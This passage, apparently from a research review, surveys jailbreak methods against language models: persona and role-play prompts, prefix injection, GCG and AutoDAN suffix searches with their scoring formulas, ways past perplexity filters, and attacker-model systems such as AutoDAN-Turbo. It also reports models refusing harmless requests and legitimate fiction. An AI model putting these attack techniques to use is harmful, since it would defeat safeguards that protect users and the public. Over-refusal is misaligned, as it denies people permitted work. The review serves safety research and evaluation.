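In their study of 92 people, self-described experts generally got more detailed answers than novices, and help from ChatGPT made no statistically significant difference. Everyone who tried the "protective imperative", the claim that an answer would keep someone safe, got at least one detailed answer. These results come from one request, for a fake news story, and misinformation was the easiest subject for every strategy in the main tests. They show that untrained people can jailbreak a model, but doing so would probably be harder with other requests.

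The most popular prompts from online communities had higher success rates than either average. In a test of 55 prompts from the 11 largest groups in the collection of 1,405 prompts, the average success rate on GPT-3.5 was 68.5%, and the best prompt reached 99.8%. Five prompts exceeded 95% on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The criterion was fairly strict, since a general description of the subject did not count as an answer. But GPT-3.5 answered 41% of the questions without a jailbreak prompt, partly because the list included requests for legal and financial advice.

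A persona can also make a model refuse a request it would otherwise fulfill. GPT-3.5 wrote a set of political campaign emails when asked plainly, but declined under one of the community prompts because the task did not suit the character it was playing.

### Persona modulation

DAN uses the same character for every request. In *Scalable and Transferable Black-Box Jailbreaks for Language Models via Persona Modulation* (2023), Shah, Feuillade-Montixi and colleagues instead chose a persona likely to help with each request. For example, a model might play an environmental extremist when asked how to disrupt companies that pollute. The persona gives the model a reason to answer the question, so there is less need to include a claim that the character ignores all rules.

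In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) tried 1,100 combinations of persona and question from Shah and colleagues' dataset, covering 44 categories of harm. They tested three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. Depending on the model, 65.3% to 88.5% of answers were harmful with the personas, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% with the questions alone. Another language model judged the answers, and its verdicts matched a human's on 91.6% of 200 answers.

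This is strong evidence that personas still worked on capable open models well after DAN had faded, because in the control the models nearly always handled the plain questions safely. One limit is that Lu and colleagues put the persona in the system prompt, where an application's developer normally gives instructions. Someone running an open model can set the system prompt, but an ordinary user of a commercial chatbot often cannot.

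The kind of character also matters. In another test, Lu and colleagues assigned Qwen 3 32B one of 275 roles, asked it an unrelated question and then asked it a harmful one. The model gave more harmful answers as a demon than as an angel, although both roles moved it about equally far from its default persona.

A persona's effect also depends on the attack used with it. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) gave models a personality and ran automated attacks on them. A conscientious personality raised the success rate on Llama-2-7B by 56 percentage points for one attack, by 4 for another and not at all for a third. No trait made models reliably more or less vulnerable.

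### Recent models

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026), from the industry consortium MLCommons, is the most useful recent comparison of strategies. It tested eight open-weight models (models whose parameters are public), including DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B. Each model received 264 harmful requests, both plainly and in jailbreak prompts.

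| Type of prompt | Unsafe answers, average of eight models |
|---|---|
| Plain request | 11.1% |
| Role-play and templates | 35.7% |
| Wrappers and schemas (the request sits inside a structured format) | 32.8% |
| Encoding, direct override and small alterations to the text | 12.0% to 14.9% |
| All attacks together | 18.7% |

Role-play has the highest success rate, and encoding a request barely improves on asking plainly. Maple and colleagues infer that giving a request a legitimate-looking frame or a structured container works better than altering its surface form. They also note that encoding may have had low success rates because some models failed to decode the request. If so, encoding could become more effective as models improve.

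The averages hide a large difference between models. For the three smallest, jailbreak prompts raised the share of unsafe answers by about 21 percentage points. Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6 gave fewer unsafe answers to jailbreak prompts than to plain requests, and GPT-OSS 120B gave only 3.3 points more. MLCommons has not published each model's results by type of attack, so the 35.7% for role-play may come largely from the small models. Role-play may well have little effect on the larger ones.

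The figure also rests on very few techniques, since only eleven attacks cover the seven reported categories. The researchers chose each attack's settings for their success on three development models. They left out an eighth category, "content framing and deception", because of a problem with the judge. They also kept the attacks' names secret to stop developers from training against them, so outsiders cannot check how much of the role-play category is fiction.

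The benchmark also leaves out closed models such as OpenAI's and Anthropic's main products, whose terms of service may forbid this kind of testing. Its ranking of strategies may therefore not apply to the newest commercial systems.

Improvised role-play did much worse than these prepared prompts. Giarrusso and colleagues report that the students in Rome succeeded in 105 of the 696 dialogues (15.1%) in which they used impersonation or fiction. Prefix injection succeeded in 31.1% of the dialogues that used it, and DAN-style prompts in 7 of 22. The numbers of successes are small, but they fit Yu and colleagues' results, in which combinations beat any single strategy.

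### Which part of a role-play prompt has the effect?

Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, separated the effects of persona, scenario and task instructions. They wrote four templates, set in academic threat analysis, military intelligence, a security exercise and historical case analysis, and tested them on four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters.

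With the complete templates, refusal rates fell from between 41.0% and 99.4% to between 0% and 10.4%, depending on the model and the set of requests. For three of the models, the plain requests included a short system message that the role-play versions lacked, so its absence may account for some of the drop.

The researchers then held the system message fixed and tried all eight combinations of the three parts. On average across models, requests and templates, harmful answers changed as follows:

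- adding the scenario to the task instructions: up 38.4 percentage points
- adding the task instructions to the scenario: up 53.7 points
- adding the persona when both were already present: up 12.4 points

The parts evidently reinforce each other, and the persona contributed least once the others were in place. The persona might add more if it came first, and a dramatic character might do more than the sober professionals in these templates. But the result shows that a "role-play" prompt can owe its success more to its instructions than to the role. Yu and colleagues' AIM prompt likewise depended as much on its ban on refusing as on its character.

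These templates are also set in workplaces, so the experiment shows the value of a plausible professional context but not how well a story would work instead.

### What counts as a success?

Maple and colleagues could not always reproduce the success rates that other researchers had published for the attacks in their benchmark, partly because newer models resist some older attacks and partly because an attack tuned to one model may fail on others. Researchers also define success differently. Some count any response that isn't a refusal, while others require a serious attempt at an answer, or an answer that achieves the harmful purpose.

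If a model agrees to play a criminal and replies with a menacing speech that contains no information, the reply would count as a success by Yu and colleagues' standard but not by the community-prompt test. Role-play is especially prone to this problem because staying in character is a way of complying.

An "empty" jailbreak gets past a model's refusal but produces nothing useful. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) addressed this problem with a benchmark that, according to Maple and colleagues, distinguishes whether a model refuses from the quality of the harmful help it gives.

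Yu and colleagues' grades suggest how much a count of non-refusals can miss. For each request, they took the grade of the most harmful of several answers, then averaged these grades. Personas and imagined scenarios averaged 0.83 on a scale where 0 is a refusal, 1 an uninformative answer and 3 a detailed one. When the researchers removed the demand for detail from their most effective prompt, the success rate changed little but the grade fell considerably.

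A jailbreak prompt may also make the model worse at the task, as when ChatGPT failed to follow the program that hid the question. More capable models lose much less of their ability, so their answers that pass a strict judge are more likely to be correct.

Scoring answers more finely helps, but raters agree less on the finer scores. Maple and colleagues give each answer two scores from 0 to 2, one for treating the harmful behaviour as acceptable and one for making it easier to carry out. For most kinds of harm, an answer that gets a 2 on either score counts as unsafe. When nine people rated the same 40 answers, their reliability was 0.88 for the final verdict but 0.54 and 0.63 for the two scores.

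The automated judge in the benchmark was much less reliable. On answers that people had already labelled, it marked 16.4% of the unsafe ones as safe and 37.9% of the safe ones as unsafe. If it had wrongly flagged safe answers at that rate across the whole benchmark, a perfectly safe model would appear to give unsafe answers 37.9% of the time, which is more than the average for any type of attack. The judge must therefore have made this error at a lower rate on the benchmark, but nobody knows how much lower.

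The judge may be wrong more often about role-play than about other attacks, because Maple and colleagues say that narrative answers are among those difficult for judges. A sinister character could raise the apparent success rate even if the answers don't help the user. Role-play probably did work better than encoding, since the gap between 35.7% and about 13% is large, but the exact size of that gap is not reliable.

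The effect of a jailbreak prompt also has to be measured against how often the model answers the same questions when asked plainly. A prompt that raises that rate from 0.5% to 65% has a much larger effect than one that raises it from 41% to 65%.

### Legitimate fiction

Training a model to refuse the frames used in role-play jailbreaks, such as a sinister persona, a lawless world or a villain explaining a plan, would also affect the many people who use them for novels, games and films. In the community collection, most jailbreak prompts are close in meaning to ordinary prompts about games, players and stories, and many of those ordinary prompts ask ChatGPT to play a character. A filter based on subject matter would have trouble telling them apart.

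Claude v1.3 refused a harmless request inside a jailbreak persona, an early example of over-refusal. Three of the large models in the MLCommons benchmark gave fewer unsafe answers under attack, and they may have done so by refusing prompts that looked like jailbreaks. But they may also have misunderstood the altered requests, or the judge may have misread their answers, and Maple and colleagues did not test which. They propose to measure refusals of the jailbreak frame separately from refusals of the request in future work. In the meantime, they advise reading safety scores alongside measures of capability, because a model that never gives a useful answer would still score as safe.

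They also suggest that developers can train models to refuse prompts with known jailbreak features without interfering much with useful work. This is plausible for garbled text or stacked encodings, which few people need, but much less so for fiction, where the suspicious feature is often what the user legitimately wants.

The alternative is to allow the frame and judge the content of the answer. The benchmark's scoring rules do roughly this. They count a narrative description of a harmful act as neutral, so a thriller in which someone plants a bomb is acceptable, but an answer is unsafe if a character recites usable instructions. The rules make no special allowance for fiction about child sexual exploitation. A model trained along these lines would still write about crime but leave out usable instructions. It would also have to detect harmful details in the middle of a story, which is harder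 than recognising a stock persona.

Experiments that alter models' internal states give some idea of how difficult it is to make a model refuse harmful requests without also refusing harmless ones. Chowdhury and colleagues paired every harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic and in the same form. When they cancelled the effect of the scenario, the models refused more of the harmful requests, but refusals of the harmless ones also rose, by 33.5 percentage points in Llama and 87.4 in Gemma. These edits were cruder than a developer's training would be, and some of the harmless requests were imperfect matches.

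Lu and colleagues had more success with a gentler method that limits how far a model can move from its default persona. It cut harmful answers to persona prompts by nearly 60% in two models without lowering their combined scores on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. Lu and colleagues also found that requests to write in a particular author's voice move models away from the default persona, so any loss of quality would be most likely to show up in fiction, which they did not test.

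## What does token-level search find when it starts from nothing?

Token-level searches that start from random or filler tokens find some of the strategies people use. The prompts they produce ask for a particular format, a foreign language, computer code or a fictional setting, and occasionally ask the model to play a role. These strategies are easiest to see in prompts from AutoDAN, which rewards readable text. Most other token-level searches produce near-gibberish, which makes it hard to tell whether a prompt contains a strategy or the person labelling it read one into it. Few researchers have counted the strategies, and those who have did little to check their labels.

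### How GCG searches, and why its output is unreadable

The standard token-level search is Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), from Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. It leaves the harmful request unchanged and adds a string of tokens, called a suffix, after it. The search then alters the suffix to make one particular opening of the reply more probable. This opening is an agreement that restates the request, such as "Sure, here is" followed by the task. If $x$ is the whole input, including the suffix, and $y_1,\ldots,y_H$ are the tokens of the wanted opening, GCG tries to minimise

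$$L(x) = -\sum_{i=1}^{H}\log p(y_i \mid x, y_1,\ldots,y_{i-1}).$$

Zou and colleagues say they took the idea of aiming for an opening that agrees to the request from the manual jailbreaking community, where users were already telling models to begin with "Sure" (prefix injection). They expected a model to continue once it had started to agree, so their formula scores only the opening of the reply. The opening has to restate the request because a search aimed only at "Sure" could succeed by finding a prompt that cancels the request and asks for a joke instead.

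There are too many possible replacements to try them all, so GCG uses the gradient to estimate, for every position in the suffix, which tokens would reduce $L$ the most. It runs the model on a random sample of these swaps to measure their real effect, keeps the best one and repeats. AutoPrompt, an older method, works almost the same way but considers only one position per step. On Vicuna, an open model trained on ChatGPT's outputs, GCG made the model reproduce a target string exactly in 88% of 100 cases, compared with 25% for AutoPrompt. GCG also got the model to go along with 99 of 100 harmful requests.

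The suffixes are unreadable because the formula has no term that favours readable text. Llama 2, for example, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so there are about $10^{90}$ possible suffixes of 20 tokens, and only a tiny share of them read as language. If many of the others also make the wanted opening probable, a search that ignores readability will nearly always find one of those. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025) describes GCG's suffixes as unintelligible, unlike handcrafted prompts, and notes that many later attacks build on GCG. But the suffixes do contain recognisable words, such as "tutorial", "format" and "summary" in the examples printed in the AutoDAN paper.

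The suffixes also work on models that the search never used, so they exploit a weakness that more than one model shares. Zou and colleagues optimised suffixes on several requests and several small open models at once, and the results succeeded up to 84% of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, 66% on PaLM-2, and only 2.1% on Claude. Zou and colleagues suggest that OpenAI's models may have been more vulnerable because Vicuna, one of the open models, had learned from ChatGPT.

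### How AutoDAN makes its prompts readable

Zhu and colleagues kept GCG's goal and added a second one, which is that the prompt should read like ordinary text. (Another attack called AutoDAN starts from human prompts.) Their search writes the suffix from left to right, one token at a time, as a language model does. It gives each candidate token $t$ the score

$$w\,\log p(\text{wanted opening}\mid \text{request, text so far, } t)\;+\;\log p(t\mid \text{request, text so far}).$$

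The first term measures how likely the token makes the wanted opening, and the second measures how likely the token is to follow the preceding text. The weight $w$ sets the balance between them.

Suppose the suffix so far is "in the form of a" and the next token has three candidates. The numbers in the table are invented and use a weight of 2.

| Candidate | Probability of the wanted opening | Probability of the token | Score |
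|---|---|---|---|
| A stray bracket | 0.05 | 0.000001 | −19.8 |
| "story" | 0.02 | 0.2 | −9.4 |
| "letter" | 0.005 | 0.3 | −11.8 |

A search without the second term would choose the bracket, because it makes the wanted opening most probable. An ordinary language model would be most likely to write "letter". AutoDAN gives "story" the highest score because it is almost as natural as "letter" and makes the opening four times as probable. If the weight were 20, the bracket would again score highest, at −73.7 against −79.8 for "story". In practice, Zhu and colleagues found that very large weights made the prompts unreadable and very small ones made them ineffective.

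The balance between the two terms also depends on the grammar. After "by inject", only "ing" fits, so the first term can't change the choice. When many words would fit, the second term scores them about equally, and the first term determines which is chosen. The search therefore has the most influence over things a writer could choose freely, such as the setting, language or format.

Like GCG, AutoDAN uses the gradient to shortlist tokens instead of measuring the first term exactly for the whole vocabulary. Readability has to count in making the shortlist too. Zhu and colleagues tested a version of GCG that penalised high perplexity only when choosing from the shortlist. Its suffixes were still hard to read, probably because a shortlist based on the gradient alone often contains no readable tokens.

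The table shows results on Vicuna-7B, averaged over five runs. Each method optimised one suffix on 25 harmful requests, and the researchers then tested that suffix on 25 others.

| Method | Perplexity of the suffix | Success, no filter | Success, perplexity filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| No suffix | – | 4.0% | 4.0% |
| GCG | 287,884 | 96.4% | 0.0% |
| GCG with a perplexity penalty | 1,143 | 86.9% | 21.1% |
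| AutoDAN | 12 | 88.0% | 88.0% |

The filter blocked suffixes with a perplexity above 884, a threshold that also blocked 10% of ordinary user prompts. The median perplexity of ordinary prompts was 126, and AutoDAN's suffixes were more predictable than that. A filter strict enough to bring AutoDAN's success below 60% would have blocked more than 90% of ordinary prompts.

On Vicuna without a filter, readability lowered the success rate by about eight percentage points. It helped when there was little training data. After training on a single request, AutoDAN's readable prompts succeeded on 77.6% of new requests, compared with 44.0% for GCG's.

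Readable prompts also transferred better. Zhu and colleagues optimised suffixes only on Vicuna-7B, then tested them on OpenAI's models through Microsoft's Azure service. AutoDAN's suffixes succeeded 66.1% of the time on GPT-3.5 and 29.4% on GPT-4, compared with 16.7% and 0% for GCG's. They did so even though Azure's filter for harmful prompts stopped more of the readable prompts (20.6%) than the unreadable ones (10.0%). The comparison is somewhat unfair to GCG, which its inventors designed to train on several models at once.

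The rate for GPT-4 is probably too high. By default, Zhu and colleagues counted any reply that did not begin with a stock refusal as a success. To check this rule, they labelled 600 replies to AutoDAN prompts by hand. The rule counted 23.5% of GPT-4's replies as successes, compared with 10.5% by hand. The gap was proportionally smaller for GPT-3.5 (73.0% against 56.8%) and Vicuna (97.0% against 85.8%).

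Llama-2-7B-chat was much harder to attack than Vicuna-7B. With more weight on getting the wanted opening in the reply, AutoDAN succeeded on 35.0% of new requests, compared with 11.7% for GCG, but the average perplexity of its suffixes rose to 769. When the researchers reduced the weight, perplexity fell to about 200 and the success rate to about 11%. They conclude that AutoDAN must give up some readability to get past stronger safety training. This matters for rediscovery because their examples of human-like strategies come from Vicuna-7B.

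### The strategies in AutoDAN's prompts

Zhu and colleagues sorted the prompts into two main strategies. In one, "shifting domains", the prompt moves the request into an unusual context. One example sets it in an imaginary futuristic city, another demands an answer only in Korean, and a third asks for an answer that works through Python code. They attribute the success of these prompts to mismatched generalization.

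Prompts of the other kind, "detailizing instructions", make specific demands about the answer, such as using an earlier answer as a template or drawing on a particular book. Zhu and colleagues link these prompts to competing objectives, but they did not test either explanation by changing one part of a prompt and keeping the rest the same.

Fiction, foreign languages, code and prescribed formats are all on the lists of human strategies. The resemblance is easy to see because the prompts are in fairly normal English, but one label is doubtful. Zhu and colleagues call the futuristic city prompt "roleplay", though it sets up a fictional scenario without giving the model a character. The prompt's full text, which appears only in the appendix, continues with a note that writing about illegal activities is not allowed, followed by what looks like a chatbot's reply asking for a more harmless version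 of the request. Either addition could have affected the model as much as the city did.

The appendix gives one labelled example of each of five techniques, which shows that AutoDAN can find them. It doesn't show how often AutoDAN finds each one, or how many successful prompts use no recognisable strategy. Some other examples in the appendix use Machiavelli as a persona, as the hand-written AIM prompt does, but these are not rediscoveries because the researchers supplied Machiavelli to show that a user can steer the search.

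The position of the suffix may explain part of the resemblance. After a request to write something, the most natural continuation is often a phrase about how to write it, such as "in Korean", "as a story" or "in a list". A full persona usually comes before the request, so a search for suffixes is unlikely to produce anything like DAN. Zhu and colleagues also ran AutoDAN with the generated text in front of the request. In the three examples they print, this text consisted of preliminary remarks about other language versions, a summary table and the length of the answer. None of these assigns a persona either, but three examples are too few to support a conclusion.

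AutoDAN also found a familiar idea when the researchers gave it a different goal, making a model reveal an application's hidden instructions. Two of the three prompts printed in the paper ask the model to repeat what came before. On Vicuna-7B, AutoDAN's prompts succeeded 95.6% of the time and a hand-written request for the previous instructions succeeded 2.0%, so small differences in wording evidently mattered a great deal.

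### A search with no readability term

AutoDAN's second term favours text that a language model assigns high probability, and the model learned those probabilities from human-written text. This term alone could explain some of the resemblance to human prompts, so a search without it is a useful comparison.

*Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors* (Nurlanov, Schmidt and Bernard, 2026) presents RAILS, a search method that starts from random tokens and needs only the probabilities that a model gives to possible next tokens. It makes random swaps, measures how each one changes the model's likelihood of beginning its reply with the wanted words, keeps the best and repeats. The scoring gives later words in that opening little weight until the model would actually produce the earlier ones.

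A model can write the target opening and then refuse anyway. RAILS therefore stores the candidates it has tried, and at the end a judge checks a varied sample of them for those that lead to harmful answers. This selection appears to matter more than the search itself. With a single prompt on Llama-2-7B, the basic search succeeded 42% of the time, about the same as GCG's 45%, while the complete method reached 78%.

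In the main tests, RAILS could try up to 20 prompts for each request. It succeeded on 90.2% of requests with Llama 2 and on all requests with three other open models. Suffixes optimised on several open models at once succeeded on 82.9% of requests with GPT-3.5 Turbo, 51.2% with Gemini 1.5 Pro and 22.0% with GPT-4 Turbo. These commercial models were already old when the paper came out. The percentages also fit a test set of only 41 requests, so 22.0% would be nine successes. Shorter suffixes transferred better than long ones, and Nurlanov and colleagues think the long ones were fitted too closely to the models used in the search.

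They report that RAILS rediscovers known jailbreak techniques, and identify six recurring strategies:

- role-playing, in which the suffix pushes the model towards a persona
- instruction manipulation, in which it overrides or redirects other instructions
- code injection, in which it imitates programming commands
- technical jargon
- formatting, in which it uses separators and other symbols
- linguistic obfuscation, in which it uses misspellings or rare syntax

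A chart in the supplement shows formatting and instruction manipulation as the most common strategies. Nurlanov and colleagues, like Zhu and colleagues, say that these strategies exploit competing objectives and mismatched generalization. But they do not describe how they assigned the labels, how many people did so or whether those people agreed. Their example of role-play is a fragment a few words long that mentions a Swedish chef.

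### Are the strategies really in the gibberish?

Someone who knows the usual jailbreak strategies could probably find traces of them in almost any jumble of words. This is a serious problem for RAILS because several of its categories describe features that random tokens would contain anyway. A model's vocabulary is full of punctuation, code fragments and pieces of foreign words, so a random string is likely to have separators, jargon and odd spellings before any search begins.

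Researchers could rule this out by mixing successful suffixes with random strings of the same length and having people label them all without knowing which were which. If formatting appeared equally often in both, it would not be a strategy the search had found. Nurlanov and colleagues report no such comparison. Chance is a less likely explanation for role-play and instruction manipulation, which require at least a persona or a command.

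Ji, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing*, had already counted strategies in GCG's output, using a somewhat better method. They were developing a defence that rewrites prompts before a model answers them. When they asked Vicuna-13B to paraphrase GCG prompts, it often turned the unreadable suffix into a coherent instruction. They sorted 100 of these paraphrases by hand:

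- output format: 25
- programming language or code: 23
- tone: 17
- role-play: 10
- another human language: 8
- other, where the paraphrase left the suffix out: 17

Role-play is much less common here than in hand-written prompts. In Yu and colleagues' collection, about four in five hand-written prompts relied mainly on a role or scenario. Even the figure of ten may be too high, since the printed example only puts the request in a "travel-related scenario" and gives the model no character. The figure for code may be inflated too. Ji and colleagues point out that many of the harmful requests in their test set already involved code, so the label may reflect the request more than the suffix. They also started from categories that earlier researchers, including Zhu and colleagues, had used for readable prompts, so they were less likely to notice anything new.

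Still, they tested whether the paraphrases capture a suffix's effect on the model. They showed people a reply from Vicuna and two paraphrases, which came from the same harmful request with different suffixes. People were asked which paraphrase matched the reply, and they chose correctly 74% of the time.

Ji and colleagues describe this 74% as close to the 83% of paraphrases they could categorise, but the two figures are not comparable, because guessing alone would give 50% on the matching task. If people recognised some of the matches and guessed the rest, a score of 74% means they recognised about 48%. On this estimate, about half of the suffixes visibly affected the reply in a way the paraphrase also captured. In one example, both the paraphrase and the reply mentioned mathematics and humour.

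The replies printed in the RAILS paper give similar evidence. One suffix contains words for dialogue, relationships and a table, scattered among fragments of other words. Some of the models answered with tables, named characters and lines of speech. GPT-4 first objected to the request and then offered what it called a fictional scenario. The models evidently treated those words in the suffix as instructions, so a prompt that doesn't read like a story can still lead a model to write fiction.

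*From Stories to Features* (2026) measures how suffixes from a faster version of GCG change a model's internal activity before the reply begins, so it doesn't rely on people to read the suffix or the reply. The suffixes consistently moved this activity towards concepts such as generating harmful content and disclosing secrets. In Qwen3-8B, one of the three largest shifts was towards fulfilling requests written in cipher. This is good evidence that gibberish can carry information that a model uses. It does little to support the particular labels, because the paper doesn't name role-play or fiction among the concepts.

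### Translating unreadable prompts into prose

If an unreadable suffix contains a strategy, we should be able to express it in ordinary language. In *Deciphering the Chaos*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) used a language model as a translator. They gave it a harmful request, a suffix that worked and the opening of the reply that the suffix was meant to produce, and told it that the suffix turned a refusal into agreement. The model interpreted the suffix, then wrote several versions of the whole prompt in normal prose.

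The translations were very effective. Li and colleagues tested them on 200 harmful requests and seven models from OpenAI and Anthropic, with up to ten attempts per request:

| Prompt | Average success on seven models |
|---|---|
| Plain request | 9.6% |
| Request with an unreadable suffix | 42.6% |
| Translation into prose | 81.8% |

Perplexity also fell, from about 2,000 to about 14 in a related test. The translations therefore solve the problem AutoDAN was designed for, but only after the search has finished.

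The success rate shows that the translator writes good jailbreak prompts, but not that it interpreted the suffix correctly. Its instructions state what the prompt has to achieve and encourage it to be imaginative, and a capable model might do well with that information alone. Li and colleagues also had the translator reword each harmful request before adding the suffix and translating. This rewording did not depend on the suffix, yet it raised the average success rate by 13.5 percentage points, while the separate step of interpreting the suffix added only 5.0 points.

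A direct test would give the translator a random suffix, or no suffix, and keep everything else the same. If the success rate stayed near 80%, the meaning of the original suffix would hardly matter. Li and colleagues' main comparisons do not include this test.

Another of their results suggests that the suffix does contribute something. They used the same translator with 25 different suffixes to attack GPT-4o-mini, and the success rate varied from 25.5% to 65.5%. The translator's instructions did not change, so the suffixes must account for at least some of that range, though random variation between runs could also account for some.

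The other result comes from a small experiment with a hand-written template. The translator's version of one gibberish suffix included instructions to write in a detached tone and a sarcastic style. When Li and colleagues added similar rules to the template, its success rate rose from 60.5% to 73.5% on GPT-4 Turbo and from 92.5% to 96.5% on GPT-3.5 Turbo. This is a cleaner test because the rest of the template stayed the same. It shows that an idea taken from a translated suffix can work in plain English, even though the original suffix may have worked for some other reason.

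The paper's examples also show how a translator can invent a strategy. One suffix begins with a made-up word that starts with "Sure". The translator treated it as the name of a technology company and wrote a prompt that presents the request as coming from that company. A reader would class this prompt as false authority or a professional pretext, but the word is more likely there because the search was optimizing for replies that begin with "Sure".

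"Sure" is common in these suffixes. Seven of the ten that Li and colleagues print in their appendix contain it, alone or inside a longer word, and several of them have a word such as "say" or "begin" nearby. These look like fragments of prefix injection, the human strategy from which GCG's objective came. The case for rediscovery is unusually clear here because the suffixes need no imaginative reading. The rediscovery is also unsurprising, since telling a model to say "Sure" is an obvious way to make it more likely to do so. Neither Ji and colleagues nor Nurlanov and colleagues give this strategy its own category.

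Ji and colleagues tested a defence in which another model paraphrases each prompt first, which gives some idea of how much of a suffix's effect survives in ordinary language when the rewriter is not trying to attack. On Vicuna-13B, paraphrasing cut the success rate of the GCG prompts they tested from 100% to 20%. It also cut the success rate of readable prompts written by an attacker model from 100% to 36%. Exact wording evidently matters even when a prompt's meaning is plain, so the drop for GCG does not prove that its suffixes work through something other than meaning.

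## What do language models find when they are set to attack?

Language models that attack other models use many of the strategies that people already use. They cite experts, move the request into a hypothetical or fictional setting, ask for the answer in another format, or tell the target to ignore its earlier instructions. When researchers train a model to attack by rewarding it for success, it tends to settle on one or two kinds of prompt, even though other kinds still work.

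Unlike GCG's suffixes, the prompts that attacker models write are ordinary prose, so a reader can look for strategies in them without deciphering them first. But these models learned to write from human text, which may have included jailbreak prompts, so a familiar strategy in their prompts is weaker evidence of rediscovery than one found by a search that starts from random tokens.

### Prompted and trained attackers

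Researchers can turn a language model into an attacker by instructing or training it. A *prompted* attacker keeps its existing parameters and receives the task, any advice and the results of its earlier attempts as text. A *trained* attacker needs little advice because it goes through reinforcement learning, which changes its parameters so that prompts like the successful ones become more probable.

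PAIR, which Chao and colleagues published in 2023, is one of the earliest prompted methods. The attacker writes a prompt, receives the target's reply with a score, and writes an improved version. TAP, from Mehrotra and colleagues, extends this into a tree by writing several new versions of each promising prompt.

Some prompted attackers are given a list of human strategies. The PAP method supplies 40 persuasion techniques, and Rainbow Teaming supplies eight strategies, including emotional manipulation and wordplay. When these attackers use a listed strategy, they are following instructions, so their prompts don't count as rediscoveries. Experiments that give the attacker no list are more informative.

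### AutoDAN-Turbo's library of strategies

Liu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *AutoDAN-Turbo*, describe a prompted system that builds its own library of strategies. (They are not the Liu and colleagues who sorted the 78 prompts from Jailbreak Chat, and their system is not a version of Zhu and colleagues' AutoDAN.)

The attacker's first instructions state the harmful request, describe the work as security research, allow any method and call for "unique persuasion methods". Persuasion is one of the eight human families, so this wording favours a known strategy before the attacker has written anything. The system therefore does not start entirely from scratch, although its designers claim it does.

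A strategy here means text that, when added to a prompt, leads to a higher score from a judge. The judge was Gemma-1.1-7B, a small Google model. To find a strategy, the system picks two past attempts at the same request. If one scored higher, another language model, the *summarizer*, compares the two prompts and identifies what improved. It records a name for the strategy, a short definition and the better prompt as an example.

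After each failed attempt, the system searches the library for past replies similar to the target's latest one and retrieves the strategies that raised the score most from that point. If the best one raised the score by more than five points, the system tells the attacker to use it. For gains of two to five points, the attacker may combine several strategies. If the gains were smaller, the attacker must avoid those strategies and try something else.

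This definition makes a strategy easy to record even when it is unclear whether the strategy works. Suppose one prompt scores 2 and another scores 7. The higher-scoring prompt quotes a professor, but it is also longer and asks for a numbered list. The summarizer might record "expert endorsement" even if the list raised the score. Wei and colleagues handled this problem by changing one element of a prompt and keeping the rest, but AutoDAN-Turbo has no equivalent step.

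The number of strategies in the library depended heavily on the attacker. It reached 73 with Gemma-7B, 56 with Llama-3-70B, and 21 with Llama-2-7B. The researchers then used the library of 21 against seven targets. It never grew while Llama-2-7B was the attacker, but six other attackers increased it to between 23 and 35 strategies. The attacker's range of ideas seems to have limited the library more than the number of weaknesses in the target did.

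These totals can include variations and combinations of the same ideas under different names, because the system shows the summarizer the existing entries and tells it not to duplicate them. The paper's opening example is a strategy called "Expert Testimony & User Experience Combo", in which the prompt cites an authority and a large number of satisfied users. A person using one of the human lists would probably file it under persuasion. The main results include the size of the library but no comparison of its entries with human strategies, so they don't show how many entries are rediscoveries.

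One experiment suggests that the library was missing some strategies that people had found. After the system had run for 3,000 iterations without adding anything, the researchers supplied seven strategies from academic papers, including ciphers, pictures made of text characters and mixtures of languages. The library grew by 12 to 14 entries, so the summarizer probably classified most of the seven as new, along with some combinations. Success rates rose by 4 to 5 percentage points in three of four comparisons. The fourth shows a larger rise, but its starting figure of 73.8% for GPT-4 Turbo conflicts with the 83.8% reported elsewhere in the paper. Several of the added strategies change the form of a request, which an attacker looking for methods of persuasion could easily miss.

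The table shows average success on eight target models, including Llama 2, Llama 3, Gemini Pro and GPT-4 Turbo. The requests come from HarmBench, a standard set of 400.

| Method | What guides the search | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| PAP | Human persuasion techniques | 11.1% |
| GCG, with suffixes found on other models | Gradients | 18.6% |
| PAIR | Earlier replies and scores | 22.8% |
| TAP | Earlier replies and scores, in a tree | 26.0% |
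| Rainbow Teaming | Eight human strategies | 33.1% |
| AutoDAN-Turbo, Llama-3-70B as attacker | Its own library | 57.7% |

PAP's low rate shows that a long list of human strategies is not enough to make a strong attacker. Practice explains little of AutoDAN-Turbo's lead. It had added to its library while attacking the same 400 requests, but its success on requests from other datasets was less than four points lower. PAIR and TAP stopped improving after about 25 attempts per request, while AutoDAN-Turbo was still improving at 125.

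AutoDAN-Turbo may succeed partly because its wording is new. With Gemma-7B as the attacker, it succeeded 83.8% of the time on GPT-4 Turbo. On the same model, a set of human-written jailbreak prompts succeeded 2.6% of the time, less often than plain requests, at 9.3%. OpenAI had evidently trained the model to resist well-known prompts, and an attacker that writes a new prompt for each request doesn't rely on those.

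The strategies did not work everywhere. On Claude 2 and Claude 2.1 they succeeded 3.0% and 1.6% of the time, about the same as the 2.0% for plain requests. The answers were often poor too. On the StrongREJECT scale, which runs from 0 to 1 and takes account of how useful an answer is, AutoDAN-Turbo averaged only 0.25, though this was almost twice the score of the next best method.

### An attacker that learns only from success

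AutoDAN-Turbo stores its strategies as text and gives them back to the attacker. Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, left out this kind of guidance. The attacker was Qwen2.5-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters, and the target was Phi-4-mini, a small model from Microsoft. The attacker's instructions contained only the harmful request and a statement that this was an authorised safety evaluation, with no strategies or examples.

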